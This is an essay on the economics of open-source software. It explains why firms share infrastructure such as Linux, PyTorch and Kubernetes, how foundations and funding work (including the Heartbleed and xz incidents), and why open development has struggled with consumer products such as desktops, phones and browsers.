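IBM released the code for Eclipse, a set of tools for writing programs, under a free licence in 2001. But IBM still controlled the project's direction, and other companies hesitated to build on it. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) summarises research by Siobhán O'Mahony and Rebecca Karp, which found that these companies became more involved after IBM handed control to a collective body.

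### Kubernetes and AV1

Kubernetes is a program that runs other programs across many servers, restarting them when they fail and adding copies when demand rises. Google released it in 2014, when Amazon was well ahead in cloud computing, the business of renting out servers. An application built around Amazon's own tools is expensive to move to another cloud, and building it on Kubernetes instead makes the move easier. Google had far fewer cloud customers to lose than Amazon, so it stood to gain if Kubernetes became the normal way to run software in the cloud.

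The evidence that Google meant Kubernetes to weaken Amazon is thin. A commenter on *Laws of Tech Economics* (gwern, 2018), a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's essay, thought Kubernetes's backers wanted to stop Amazon's interface from becoming the industry standard. Gwern's own list sets Amazon against Kubernetes but cites no source. Google's engineers may just have wanted others to use and improve a good tool.

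Amazon began selling a managed version of Kubernetes in 2018 and remained the largest cloud company for years afterwards, so Kubernetes didn't take away its lead. Kubernetes may still have weakened Amazon's hold on its customers in a way that market share doesn't measure, because a customer who can leave is in a better position to ask for a discount.

In the mid-2010s, the main format for compressing high-resolution video was HEVC, and several groups of patent owners wanted royalties for it. In 2015, companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix formed the Alliance for Open Media with the stated aim of developing a royalty-free format, and they released AV1 in 2018. None of them mainly sells video formats. Netflix sells subscriptions and Google's YouTube sells advertising, and both spend less on delivering video if the format is free and compresses it well. The members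 compete in several markets, but they had the same reason to avoid the patent owners' charges.

However, the Alliance's licence covers only its members' patents. In 2020, Sisvel, a patent-licensing company, began asking device makers for AV1 royalties on behalf of patent owners outside the Alliance. So publishing the code didn't fully open the layer, because outsiders could still claim patent rights over what the code does.

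### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

PyTorch is a framework for building, training and running neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Meta released it around the start of 2017, and Meta employees have written about 70% of the changes since. Almost 70% of the machine-learning papers that come with code use it. In September 2022, Meta handed the project to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The first board had members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022).

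When Meta handed over control of PyTorch, the licence stayed just as permissive, so the handover didn't change who could use the code. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle could therefore use it to study whether Meta's control had been keeping others away.

They expected the answer to depend on what a company used PyTorch for. A company that builds an application on PyTorch needs only the standard commands, which Meta was unlikely to change much. A chip maker has to write code that connects PyTorch to its own chips, and that code is worth little if PyTorch stops supporting them. Meta could have dropped that support after the chip maker had paid for the work. This danger, which economists call hold-up, discourages companies from investing in something another firm controls.

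Yue and Nagle collected the contributions of 4,138 people between April 2020 and September 2023. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta and the Linux Foundation had told a few companies about the plan before the public announcement. The table shows the share of each group's contributors who were active in an average month, calculated from the paper's regression results.

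| Contributors' employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| All other companies | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Chip makers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Cloud companies and application developers | 12% | 12% | 11% |

Activity at the chip makers doubled after the handover, and activity across all outside companies rose about 35%. Yue and Nagle report these increases as 47% and about 26% because they divide by the level after the change instead of the level before it. The increase for chip makers is statistically significant, but the increase for all outside companies isn't, so it could be chance.

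ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and could have drawn chip makers into AI software anyway. But in the study's comparison with TensorFlow, a competing framework that stayed under Google's control, chip makers' activity didn't rise relative to that of other companies, so a general rush into AI doesn't explain the difference. Board seats don't explain the increase either, because it was larger at chip makers that had no seat on the first board.

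Nvidia was the exception and contributed less after the handover. It had contributed heavily for years, and until March 2021 its graphics chips were the only ones with full support in PyTorch. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had less to fear from Meta, because so many people used its chips, and less to gain once it had to share influence with its competitors. Google became more active, and almost all of its work went into making PyTorch run on its own AI chips.

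Because the whole project changed hands at once, the study has no completely unaffected group to compare with. It also covers only one project, and Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation. Still, hold-up would produce the contrast between chip makers and other companies, and few other explanations predict it.

Handing over PyTorch did little to share out Meta's costs. Meta's activity fell as the chip makers' activity rose, so the total hardly grew. Meta may instead gain as a buyer of huge numbers of chips, because Nvidia has less power to charge high prices if PyTorch also works well on chips from AMD, Intel and Google. This is an inference from Meta's position, and the study doesn't test it.

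Meta gave a different reason in its announcement, which was that a varied board would make decisions in the open for many years. Meta's leaders had earlier said they invested in PyTorch partly to control the technology's future. Yue and Nagle speculate that sole control became less valuable to Meta as it became clearer how to make money from AI. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) notes that Mark Zuckerberg has talked about the improvements that outside developers send back.

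Meta kept some control over PyTorch. The foundation took over the project's assets and funding, but the technical leadership stayed the same, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could complete the final step of adding a change to the main code, because Meta ran its own systems directly from it. Chip makers still invested more, perhaps because they cared mainly about whether Meta could decide alone to abandon their hardware.

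### When rivals benefit too

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple all build AI systems with PyTorch, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *The Open Language of AI*. Meta has therefore paid for tools that help some of its strongest competitors. Opening any layer can help rivals in this way, so it is worthwhile only if the company gains more than it loses. The losses include the cost of the work, any sales of the layer itself, and the customers who leave for rivals that the free software has made stronger.

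The whole gain can disappear if the open layer also makes it easier to enter the firm's own market. Take the firm that earned 1,600 when its rival controlled the other layer and 3,600 once that layer was open. Suppose one equally good competitor enters its market. If the two compete by choosing how much to sell, as in the standard Cournot model, each earns (a − c)²/9, which is 1,600 again. The firm then earns no more than it did at the start, and it has also paid for the open layer. If they compete on price instead, and customers see no difference between their products, the firm's profit falls to zero.

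IBM lost its advantage in PCs in much this way. The details it published let other companies make cheap add-ons, but they also helped competitors copy the whole computer. IBM later tried to regain control with a new, patented internal design, but the other manufacturers kept using the old one. IBM eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo.

Spolsky warned about Sun, which made its money from hardware. Sun supported free software that would make computers cheaper to run, but it also promoted Java, a programming language whose programs run on any manufacturer's machine. Java made it easier for Sun's customers to buy their next computer from someone else. Spolsky asked in 2002 where Sun would find its profit if both hardware and software became commodities. Oracle agreed to buy Sun in 2009, although cheaper servers running Linux would have hurt Sun even without Java.

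Meta took less of a risk with PyTorch. It sold advertising, not AI frameworks or cloud computing, so it lost few customers when Amazon or Microsoft had a better framework. Google competes with Meta for advertising, but it already had TensorFlow, PyTorch's main rival, and would have gained little from access to PyTorch. Google's contributions mostly helped PyTorch run on one more brand of chip.

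## Why does open development work for infrastructure, and where does it fail?

Linux, Kubernetes and PyTorch are infrastructure, software that other programs depend on and most people never see. Companies have shared the cost of infrastructure more successfully than the cost of most other software. Low copying costs can't fully explain this, because all software is cheap to copy.

Open development works for infrastructure partly because many firms need the same infrastructure and few customers choose a firm based on it. For example, an airline, a bank and a film studio all need database software that doesn't lose records when the power fails, and they can share it.

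The people who run infrastructure can usually program. When a server crashes, the engineer in charge can read the code, find the fault and send a fix to the project, whereas someone whose photo app crashes can usually only report it. Supercomputer centres go furthest in modifying the code they run. OMG! Ubuntu (2017) reported that most of the fastest machines ran versions of Linux that specialists had heavily adapted.

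Engineers can also measure much of what they want from infrastructure. If Intel proposes a change that should speed up file storage, AMD's engineers can run it and time the result. A maintainer can therefore accept code from a stranger or a competitor without trusting the sender's motives.

Infrastructure also suits open development because it often divides into parts that people can change separately. A driver, for example, is the code that lets an operating system use a particular piece of hardware. Intel can rewrite the driver for its network card without touching AMD's graphics driver, as long as both still connect to the rest of the kernel in the agreed way. Competitors can therefore work on the same project for years and rarely need to agree on anything.

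### What a neutral foundation adds

An open licence lets anyone copy the code, but it doesn't settle who owns the project's name and website or who decides which changes go into the main version. A company that controls these can favour its own products. Others could fork the code, but they would need a new name and have to persuade users to switch. Many projects therefore give the name and website to a foundation, a non-profit organisation that holds them for all its members and sets rules for making decisions.

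*GTM Playbook for Open Source* (Meier, 2026) describes this from the perspective of a Swiss cloud services company. Before building a service on an open project, such firms wanted to know whether they would be stuck if its owner closed or changed course. They committed to projects held by a foundation and hedged on the others. This is one person's experience, but chip makers likewise invested more in PyTorch once Meta had handed it to a foundation.

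Giving a project away is harder for a small company. Meier mentions months of negotiation, investors who valued the company partly for its code, and the danger that a larger competitor will benefit more from the project than the company does. Google could take that risk with Kubernetes because it had plenty of other income.

In P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy* (2026), the investor Bill Gurley calls open-source foundations a "referee". He argues that Google regained control of Android more easily because the alliance of phone companies behind it had no such referee. Roden, who runs a German software company, is more sceptical in *Open source is not the problem, but its misuse by corporations*, pointing out that the big foundations get much of their money from the same corporations that profit from the projects.

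A foundation with several strong rivals on its board can stop any one of them from taking over, but it can't stop the funders as a group from setting the priorities. Volunteers and small suppliers may have little influence over projects that greatly affect them.

Foundations also have to obey the law where they are based. In October 2024, several Russian developers lost their positions as Linux maintainers. The Linux Foundation later explained that this was to comply with sanctions, as LWN noted in its review of 2025. The organisation behind RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands, is based in Switzerland, and Meier considers it effectively sanction-proof for that reason. That seems too strong, since its American members still have to follow American law.

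### Linux and PostgreSQL today

In November 2017, Linux ran on all of the 500 fastest supercomputers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017). Command Linux, a statistics site, reports that this was still true in November 2025. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranking. It has custom processors and its own system for connecting them, but it runs Kylin, a Chinese operating system based on Linux. The top ten stayed the same in November, according to TOP500 (2026).

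Figures for ordinary servers are less reliable. According to Command Linux, Linux runs 83.5% of the machines that researchers rent from Amazon's cloud. Gurley cites a 2025 Linux Foundation survey in which open source had a 55% share in operating systems and 45% in databases. As with the foundation's other surveys, the respondents may be unusually keen on open source.

PostgreSQL is an open-source database that grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, about 56% said they used it, more than any other database. Roden writes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon employ most of the people who develop its core. This probably overstates the three companies' role, because specialist firms such as EnterpriseDB have long employed several of the leading developers.

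Microsoft's involvement is still surprising, because it sells a competing database, SQL Server. Roden's explanation is that Microsoft earns money whenever a customer runs PostgreSQL on its cloud, Azure. So it can afford to lose some SQL Server sales if it gains enough cloud customers. This motive is closer to making a complement cheaper than to saving on a cost centre.

PostgreSQL also shows that a project can stay independent without a large foundation. A small core team oversees it, and by long-standing custom no company may employ more than half of the team. When a merger threatened to break this rule in 2020, the team added members from other companies.

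### Raymond's conditions for opening code

Eric Raymond drew up his own list in another chapter of *The Magic Cauldron*, *When to be Open, When to be Closed*. He thought a company had more reason to open its software if:

- reliability, stability and the ability to handle growth are critical
- only independent review can readily show that the code is correct
- users need the software to keep control of their business
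- the software provides common infrastructure for computing or communication
- engineers elsewhere already know the main techniques.

Software can come to meet the last condition over time. For months after the game Doom came out in 1993, competitors couldn't work out how it drew scenes so quickly on weak computers. They eventually caught up, and the game's makers released the code in late 1997.

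Raymond's answer also depended on who owned the software. A company that sold a program for planning how to cut logs into planks asked him whether to make it open source. He advised against it because the program was the company's product and sawmills could manage without it if they had to. He said his answer might have been very different for a manufacturer of sawmill equipment, because a free program would have made its machines more valuable.

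Raymond bases his fourth condition on trust, because companies prefer shared infrastructure in which everyone has the same rights. His example is the internet's basic protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data. Companies promoted closed alternatives, such as DECNET, for about fifteen years before the protocols that nobody owned became standard.

The second condition is compatible with the idea that infrastructure suits sharing because engineers can test it, since tests and reviews catch different faults. A test can show that a change makes a database slower, but not that an attacker will never get in, because the tester doesn't know every trick an attacker might try. Someone has to read the code and think about what could go wrong.

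An open licence lets anyone review the code but doesn't fund that work, so it doesn't guarantee the open review that Raymond called "the only scalable method for achieving high reliability and quality". According to LWN, 51.4% of the changes in Linux 6.16 carried a reviewer's name and 9.4% carried a tester's. These figures undercount the checking, because maintainers also look at the remaining changes and many people test code without adding their names. But Linux is one of the best-funded open projects, and smaller ones have far fewer people to check anything. Publishing code also helps attackers look for faults, so it may not make a program safer unless defenders look too.

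### Heartbleed and xz

OpenSSL is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs to encrypt the traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2012, a new version let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. The sender also stated how long the message was, and OpenSSL didn't check this number. An attacker could send one byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret key that protected the site.

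This fault, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014, more than two years after the faulty version came out. A reviewer had missed it. Researchers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon later found it independently, so outside review did work, but much too late. By one estimate, about half a million websites were vulnerable.

OpenSSL had one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its finances. It earned more from contracts, but those customers mostly paid for features and certifications they wanted. Nobody paid for a general search for faults, although it would have benefited every user.

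An attacker deliberately planted a backdoor in xz, a set of file-compression tools that Lasse Collin had maintained for years, largely alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes, while other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and should let someone else help. In June 2022, Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an "unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing the backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers.

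Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so people who read only the public source code wouldn't have found the complete attack. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, discovered the attack in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, two widely used versions of Linux, but not their stable releases. Freund could investigate because the code was open and he had the skill and time, but the discovery depended heavily on luck.

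### Why small components get so little money

The Linux Foundation measures how many people account for more than half of a project's activity, and rates the Linux kernel's contributor diversity as excellent. xz, by contrast, mostly depended on one person. Linux attracts many paid contributors partly because some companies, such as Intel, gain enough from their own changes to pay for the work.

Small components rarely have a user that gains enough to fund maintenance alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 firms use a library and a full-time maintainer would cost $150,000 a year. If better maintenance is worth $1,000 a year to each firm, the total benefit is $10 million, about 67 times the cost. But no firm will spend $150,000 to gain $1,000. Split equally, the cost would be $15 per firm, which is less than most companies spend to approve a payment.

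Most firms that use a small library also leave it unmodified, so contributing wouldn't save them any rework. Many don't know they use it, because it came with some other program. As a result, nobody budgets for its upkeep.

The same problem affects shared services. LWN reported that Freedesktop.org, which hosts much of the development of Linux's graphics software, had to find a new hosting provider in 2025 after its existing one asked it to leave or start paying.

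An industry fund can reduce this problem by collecting larger payments and spreading them over many projects. Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years, almost $4 million in total. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code.

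Its successor, the Open Source Security Foundation, began in 2020. In early 2022, Google and Microsoft put $5 million into its Alpha-Omega project, which pays for security work on important open-source software. That May, the foundation presented a two-year plan costing about $150 million, and Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged $30 million towards it. Collin wrote his message about his unpaid hobby in June.

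The funds have grown, but they still have to work out which components matter before something goes wrong. OpenSSL was an obvious choice after Heartbleed, but a compression tool with one tired maintainer was much easier to overlook. A trustworthy second reviewer would have helped that project more than money for new code. Reviewers are scarce even in Linux, where a long-time kernel maintainer stepped down in November 2026 after a flood of AI-generated submissions (TechPowerUp, *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*).

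### Why OpenStack didn't displace Amazon

OpenStack was well funded but failed to displace Amazon, the market leader. Rackspace, a hosting company, and NASA launched it in 2010 as open software for running a cloud. IBM, HP, Cisco, Intel and Red Hat joined them, and a foundation took charge of the project in 2012. Many backers hoped it would give customers an alternative to Amazon.

HP said in 2014 that it would spend $1 billion over two years on its OpenStack-based cloud business, but it closed its public cloud in January 2016. Cisco closed its own in 2017, and Intel stopped funding an OpenStack development centre it had set up with Rackspace the same year. By then, Rackspace was also selling support for Amazon's cloud. Gurley writes that Amazon's cloud had revenue of $142 billion a year at the end of 2025 and was still the market leader.

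One likely reason is that software was only part of Amazon's advantage. Amazon also had huge data centres, years of experience running them and a long list of other services. A competitor could download OpenStack for free, but it still had to build and run everything else. Gurley notes that Amazon built its cloud largely on open-source components, so it had already benefited from free software.

Another problem was that OpenStack's backers HP, Cisco and Rackspace wanted to sell clouds, so the project was close to the business they hoped to profit from. Each had a reason to add features that set its version apart, which made it harder for customers to switch between versions. OpenStack worked reasonably well as a way of sharing costs, and did better with organisations that needed a cloud for their own use, such as the physics laboratory CERN, the retailer Walmart and many telephone companies.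 Its foundation's 2022 survey counted more than 40 million processor cores running it.

But a shared project may not weaken a leading supplier, even when the project's members are that supplier's customers. Telephone companies have worked together on open networking software since 2018 through LF Networking, a Linux Foundation group. They hoped to pay less to equipment makers such as Cisco. Cisco's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was still 65% to 68% in its 2025 financial year. Gurley calls the result mixed and points to falling sales and job cuts at Nokia and Ericsson. However, the world market for telecom equipment shrank by 11% in 2024, so these companies might have struggled anyway.

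### Intel's second thoughts

In October 2025, Kevork Kechichian, the head of Intel's data-centre business, said Intel needed to use its open-source software to its own advantage and "not let everyone else take it and run with it". He also said he was proud of Intel's contributions and that the company would "keep on doing that", provided the contributions gave Intel an edge. His remarks were milder than the headline of Notebookcheck's *Intel slashes open-source contributions in the name of competiton*, which took them as a sign of large cuts.

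Some of Intel's open-source work helps its rivals. Intel says it contributes to projects such as Linux and PyTorch so that they run as well as possible on its chips, which most large cloud companies use. But AMD's server processors run largely the same programs, so a general improvement to Linux can help AMD just as much. A driver for Intel's own hardware gives AMD little direct benefit. If Intel wanted only to stop helping competitors, it would cut the general work and keep the drivers.

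Intel's actual cuts didn't follow that pattern. In July 2025, Intel ended Clear Linux, its own high-performance version of Linux, and immediately stopped issuing security fixes for it (Tom's Hardware, *Intel axes Clear Linux, the fastest distribution on the market*). But layoffs and departures that year also left several drivers for Intel's own modems and other hardware without a maintainer (Tom's Hardware, *Major Intel Linux driver projects are dying due to Intel layoffs*). *Intel's Linux Exodus* (It's FOSS) also lists the driver that reads the temperature of Intel's processors. Volunteers often adopt such code, but *Linux at risk* (TechRadar) warns that complex drivers are hard to maintain without the engineers who wrote them.

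When Intel was short of money and cutting almost everywhere, its work on Linux fell by less than its workforce. The workforce shrank by about 22% in 2025, from 108,900 to 85,100, according to *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results* (Millward, 2026). LWN found that Intel's employees wrote 1,755 of the changes in Linux 6.15, released in May 2025, or 12.0% of the total. Their 10.8% share of version 7.0, released eleven months later, comes to about 1,540 changes, a drop of 12%, and Intel was still the largest contributor. These counts vary from one release to the next, and they don't show whether the remaining engineers were maintaining the most important parts.

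Infrastructure work is easy to cut because the harm comes later than the saving. When Intel lays off a driver's maintainer, it saves a salary and the driver keeps working. Months or years later, a change elsewhere in the kernel may break the driver, and some customers may choose AMD the next time they buy servers. Managers would find it hard to trace any lost sales back to the layoff. A company that sold the driver would at least see the revenue it was putting at risk.

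Intel cut its open-source work further in 2026, when it closed the programme that promoted it. It had also dropped dozens of smaller projects since late 2025, many of them not central to its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open-source evangelism program and archives key community projects*. But in March 2026, Linux Journal's *#Intel* page reported that Intel was looking to hire engineers to improve its Linux graphics drivers, which help it sell its chips.

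## Why has open development struggled with consumer products?

Linux runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers but only about 6% of desktop and laptop computers. The kernel is largely the same in both, so its quality can't explain the gap. People buying a home computer also need programs they can use without training, someone to call when it breaks, and a shop willing to sell it. Sharing code lowers the cost of providing these much less than it lowers the cost of developing a kernel.

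A household has no software budget to cut, unlike a bank that shares database software to reduce a bill it already pays. As with small software components, each user gains too little to fund the work alone. If a better photo program is worth $5 a year to each of a million people, a company with a closed program could charge each of them $3 and collect $3 million a year, because people who don't pay can't use it. An open project can ask for donations, but most people will use the program without giving anything.

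Companies also have less reason to work together on consumer products, because design, brand and support are differentiating in Perens's sense. If two phone makers share a design, each gives up a reason for people to choose its phone over the other's.

Office software is a harder case for this argument. Companies and governments pay for it every year and rarely sell it, so they should want to share it. Open office suites exist, but switching to them is expensive, and outsiders keep sending files in Microsoft's formats. Munich's city council decided in 2003 to move about 14,000 computers to Linux and voted in 2017 to return to Windows. Governments are still trying, though. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein began moving about 30,000 computers to an open office suite in 2024.

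### Why complaints don't become repairs

Most users of any open program contribute nothing. Nichols and Twidale (2002), in *Usability and Open Source Software*, cite an estimate that about 99% of Apache web server users were passive. They also quote a participant in Mozilla, the browser project that later produced Firefox, who guessed that far fewer than 1% of its users ever reported a bug.

Apache led its market even though most of its users were passive, so passive users can't be the whole problem. Whether the few who contribute resemble the other users probably matters more. The people who improved Apache ran websites, as its other users did, so a fix that helped one of them usually helped the rest. Mozilla had received more than 150,000 bug reports by 2002, but they came overwhelmingly from technically skilled people and concerned what the program did, not how easy it was to use. Someone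 who couldn't find the print button was unlikely to register with a bug database and write a report.

Usability work is also harder to divide than work on drivers, because fixing a confusing menu may require changes across the whole program. If ten contributors each improve one screen in their own way, the program can become harder to use. Nichols and Twidale add that projects are reluctant to delete a feature because doing so may offend the volunteer who wrote it. GNOME, one of the main desktops for Linux, once offered five different clocks.

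Open projects did better with usability problems that contributors could work on separately from the rest of the design. Volunteers translated menus into many languages, and the Debian project made Linux much easier to install by automating a long series of manual steps.

Nichols and Twidale present most of their explanations as hypotheses. They knew of only one study that compared the usability of an open program with that of a closed one, and the open program, StarOffice, had started as a closed product. The study compared it with Microsoft Excel. Coding models have since weakened one barrier, because people who can't program can now describe a problem and get working code. But someone still has to decide whether the change suits everyone else, and maintainers already have too many patches to review.

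### Licences for consumer software

In *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (2005), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied how licences differ with a program's audience, using May 2002 data on 38,610 projects on SourceForge, then a popular site for hosting open code. They called a licence restrictive if it requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code. A highly restrictive licence also forbids combining the code with closed software. The main example is the General Public License (GPL), which Linux uses.

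| Intended audience | Share of projects with highly restrictive licences | Share of other projects |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 62.3% | 42.0% |
| Software developers | 57.3% | 78.5% |
| System administrators | 29.5% | 23.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a project can have several audiences. After allowing for differences such as topic and operating system, a project for end users was 23% more likely to use only highly restrictive licences than one for developers.

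Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers have less to gain from contributing to consumer products. A programmer who improves a tool for other programmers can impress people who may read the code and offer a job, but most users of a game or photo program never look at the code. The project's leader therefore has to offer contributors something else, such as a licence that stops companies from turning their work into a closed product. That licence also makes the code less attractive to companies that want to add their own closed features, so consumer projects may have more trouble getting corporate money.

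The data cover licence choices, not success, and some programmers chose the GPL on principle. But the data do suggest that developers often tried to make consumer software. Between 42% and 62% of all projects listed end users among their audiences, though roughly 30% of the projects on the site were still at the planning stage.

### Linux on the desktop

*Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter* (Pomeyrol, 2026) reports that StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, put Linux at 6.12% of PCs worldwide in November 2026. The figure had risen from 3.81% in May to 8.76% in August and dropped to 4.54% in September. These swings probably reflect errors in the estimates, since millions of people are unlikely to have installed Linux over the summer and removed it in the autumn.

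*Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven* (Harper, 2026) reports the suspicion that automated traffic caused the rise. AI agents often browse the web from Linux servers, and websites may count them as people with Linux PCs. StatCounter says it filters out bots, but Pomeyrol doubts that it catches every agent. StatCounter's "unknown" category also disappeared during the year, so part of the increase may be due to a change in labelling.

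The long-term rise is easier to believe. The Stochastic Parrot's *Is open source eating proprietary?* (2026), an automated analysis of StatCounter's data, gives Linux an average of 0.68% in 2009 and 4.99% in the year to October 2026. The later average includes the odd summer figures, but even the May figure is more than five times the 2009 average.

Red Hat, which makes its money from Linux, decided against selling a desktop version to consumers. In April 2008, it explained that desktops were much harder to profit from than servers. Its business customers would pay for support because a broken server cost them money every minute, but few households would pay a yearly fee to keep a free system running.

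### Firefox's rise and decline

Netscape released its browser's source code in March 1998, but few outsiders contributed. When Jamie Zawinski, who had helped to start the project, resigned a year later, he counted about a hundred full-time Netscape developers and about thirty part-time outsiders. By then, the developers had decided to replace much of the old code with a new engine. The resulting browser, Mozilla 1.0, came out in June 2002, when Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market.

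Firefox began that year as a reaction to Mozilla's main program, which combined a browser with email, chat and a web-page editor. A small group reduced it to a browser and strictly limited who could change the code, because they thought a large team slowed development. Anyone could still read and copy the code. Letting a few people control the design helped the most successful open consumer program of its time avoid some of the problems that Nichols and Twidale described.

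Firefox 1.0 followed in November 2004. Microsoft had almost stopped improving Internet Explorer after 2001, while Firefox offered tabs and blocked pop-up ads. Firefox's share peaked near 30% in 2009, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*. Google had released Chrome the year before and promoted it heavily on its own websites. Firefox had 5.64% of desktop browsing in November 2026, up from 4.26% a year earlier (Cubbins, 2026, *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*).

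Google has paid for most of Firefox's development in return for being the browser's default search engine. The Mozilla Corporation had revenue of $66.8 million in 2006, 85% of it from Google, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. According to Fortune (2024), Google provided $510 million of the $593 million in Mozilla's 2021–2022 accounts, or 86%. Mozilla's income grew almost ninefold while Firefox lost most of its market share.

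Mozilla can publish Firefox's code without losing its main income because Google pays to reach Firefox's users, and a competitor that copies the browser doesn't get those users. Mozilla also controls the Firefox name. In 2006, Debian had to rename its modified version "Iceweasel", and it used that name for about ten years.

But Mozilla now depends on payments from Google, which makes a competing browser. In August 2024, a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement. A year later, the judge let the payments continue, with limits. In August 2026, Mozilla warned that it could have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" if tougher penalties ended the payments, according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla obviously wants to keep the money, but its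 accounts make the warning plausible.

### Three phone systems that failed

Symbian was the leading smartphone system, with about 47% of the smartphones sold in 2009, when Nokia and its partners released its code in February 2010. Its makers had designed it for phones with keypads, and it was awkward to use on touchscreens like the iPhone's. Samsung and Sony Ericsson stopped making Symbian phones later that year. In February 2011, Nokia chose Microsoft's Windows Phone as its main system. The code had been open for only a year, so the release probably neither caused the decline nor had time to stop it.

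Mozilla built Firefox OS for cheap phones, with apps that worked like web pages. The first models went on sale in July 2013. WhatsApp never released an official version for the system, which made the phones hard to sell in countries where people used WhatsApp every day. In December 2015, Mozilla stopped developing it for phones sold through mobile networks. Another company then used a fork, KaiOS, on simple keypad phones, a different product from the one Mozilla had planned. KaiOS did get WhatsApp, and Google invested $22 million in the company in 2018, so the code was evidently good enough for a product.

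In 2013 Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, tried to crowdfund $32 million for a phone that could double as a desktop computer. It received pledges of about $12.8 million and never made the phone. The first phone to run its operating system, Ubuntu Touch, came out in 2015, and Canonical stopped developing the system in 2017. Volunteers still maintain it, but very few people use it.

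All three needed apps from other companies. App developers wait for a system to have many users, and people wait for it to have the apps they want. Open code doesn't solve this, because a phone's owner can't use the source code to add a missing banking app. A closed system can have the same problem, and Windows Phone failed too even though Microsoft had far more money than Mozilla or Canonical.

### What Google keeps closed in Android

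Android ran on about 72% of smartphones and other mobile devices in December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Usage share of operating systems*. It is the clearest example of consumers using open software, but only part of it is open. Anyone may copy and use the base, which includes the Linux kernel and the code that runs apps, without asking Google. Phone makers need a licence from Google for the closed parts, which include its app store, Maps, Gmail, and Play Services, a program that many apps need for notifications and location.

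Amazon tried to do without that licence. Its Fire Phone, released in July 2014, used a modified version of the open base with Amazon's own app store, which had far fewer apps. Three months later, Amazon wrote off $170 million, largely because of unsold phones. The phone's high price may have hurt it as much as the missing apps.

Phone makers in China sell hundreds of millions of Android phones without Google's services, which are mostly unavailable there. They replace Google's closed app store with their own closed stores. Samsung does use Google's services, but puts its own closed interface on top of Android. These companies all want to control what their customers see without paying for a whole operating system.

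Google also developed most of Android in private, and since March 2025 it has done all of the work on its internal copy and published the source code when a version is ready. Because so little of the development is open, Android's success is weak evidence that open development can produce a good consumer product. Google funded Android mainly to protect search, as Gurley argued, so it didn't need outsiders to share the cost.

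Browsers have a similar division. Google adds closed components to Chromium to make Chrome, and Microsoft does the same with Edge. Vivaldi, a small Norwegian browser company, publishes its changes to Chromium but keeps its interface closed. It estimates that the interface is only about 5% of the code. Nichols and Twidale noted in 2002 that Apple had taken this approach with OS X, putting a closed interface on a partly open base. Consumer AI assistants may develop the same way, since Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that most people will use a developer's cheap interface even when they could download the model.

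### Valve's insurance against Microsoft

Valve typically keeps 30% of the price of games it sells through Steam. Microsoft put this income at risk when it added an app store to Windows 8 in 2012. That July, Valve's head, Gabe Newell, called Windows 8 "a catastrophe for everyone in the PC space" and described Valve's support for Linux as a hedging strategy. This is better evidence of motive than exists for most companies, because Newell gave the reason before the work had paid off.

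Valve's first Linux gaming computers, released in 2015, sold poorly because too few games ran on them. In 2018, Valve released Proton, which lets many Windows games run on Linux without modification. Proton builds on Wine, an open-source project that volunteers and a small company had worked on for decades. Valve then used Proton in the Steam Deck, a handheld console that went on sale in February 2022 and runs SteamOS, Valve's own version of Linux.

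Linux ran on an average of 0.56% of the computers in Valve's monthly Steam survey in 2018 and 3.84% in the first eleven months of 2026, according to GaugeDB's *Steam Linux Market Share* (2026). Its share in November 2026 was 4.18%. The survey samples computers with Steam installed, so it is less exposed to web bots than StatCounter's figures, but it has other problems. Linux's share jumped from 2.23% in February 2026 to 5.33% in March, and it tends to fall when more Chinese-language users take part.

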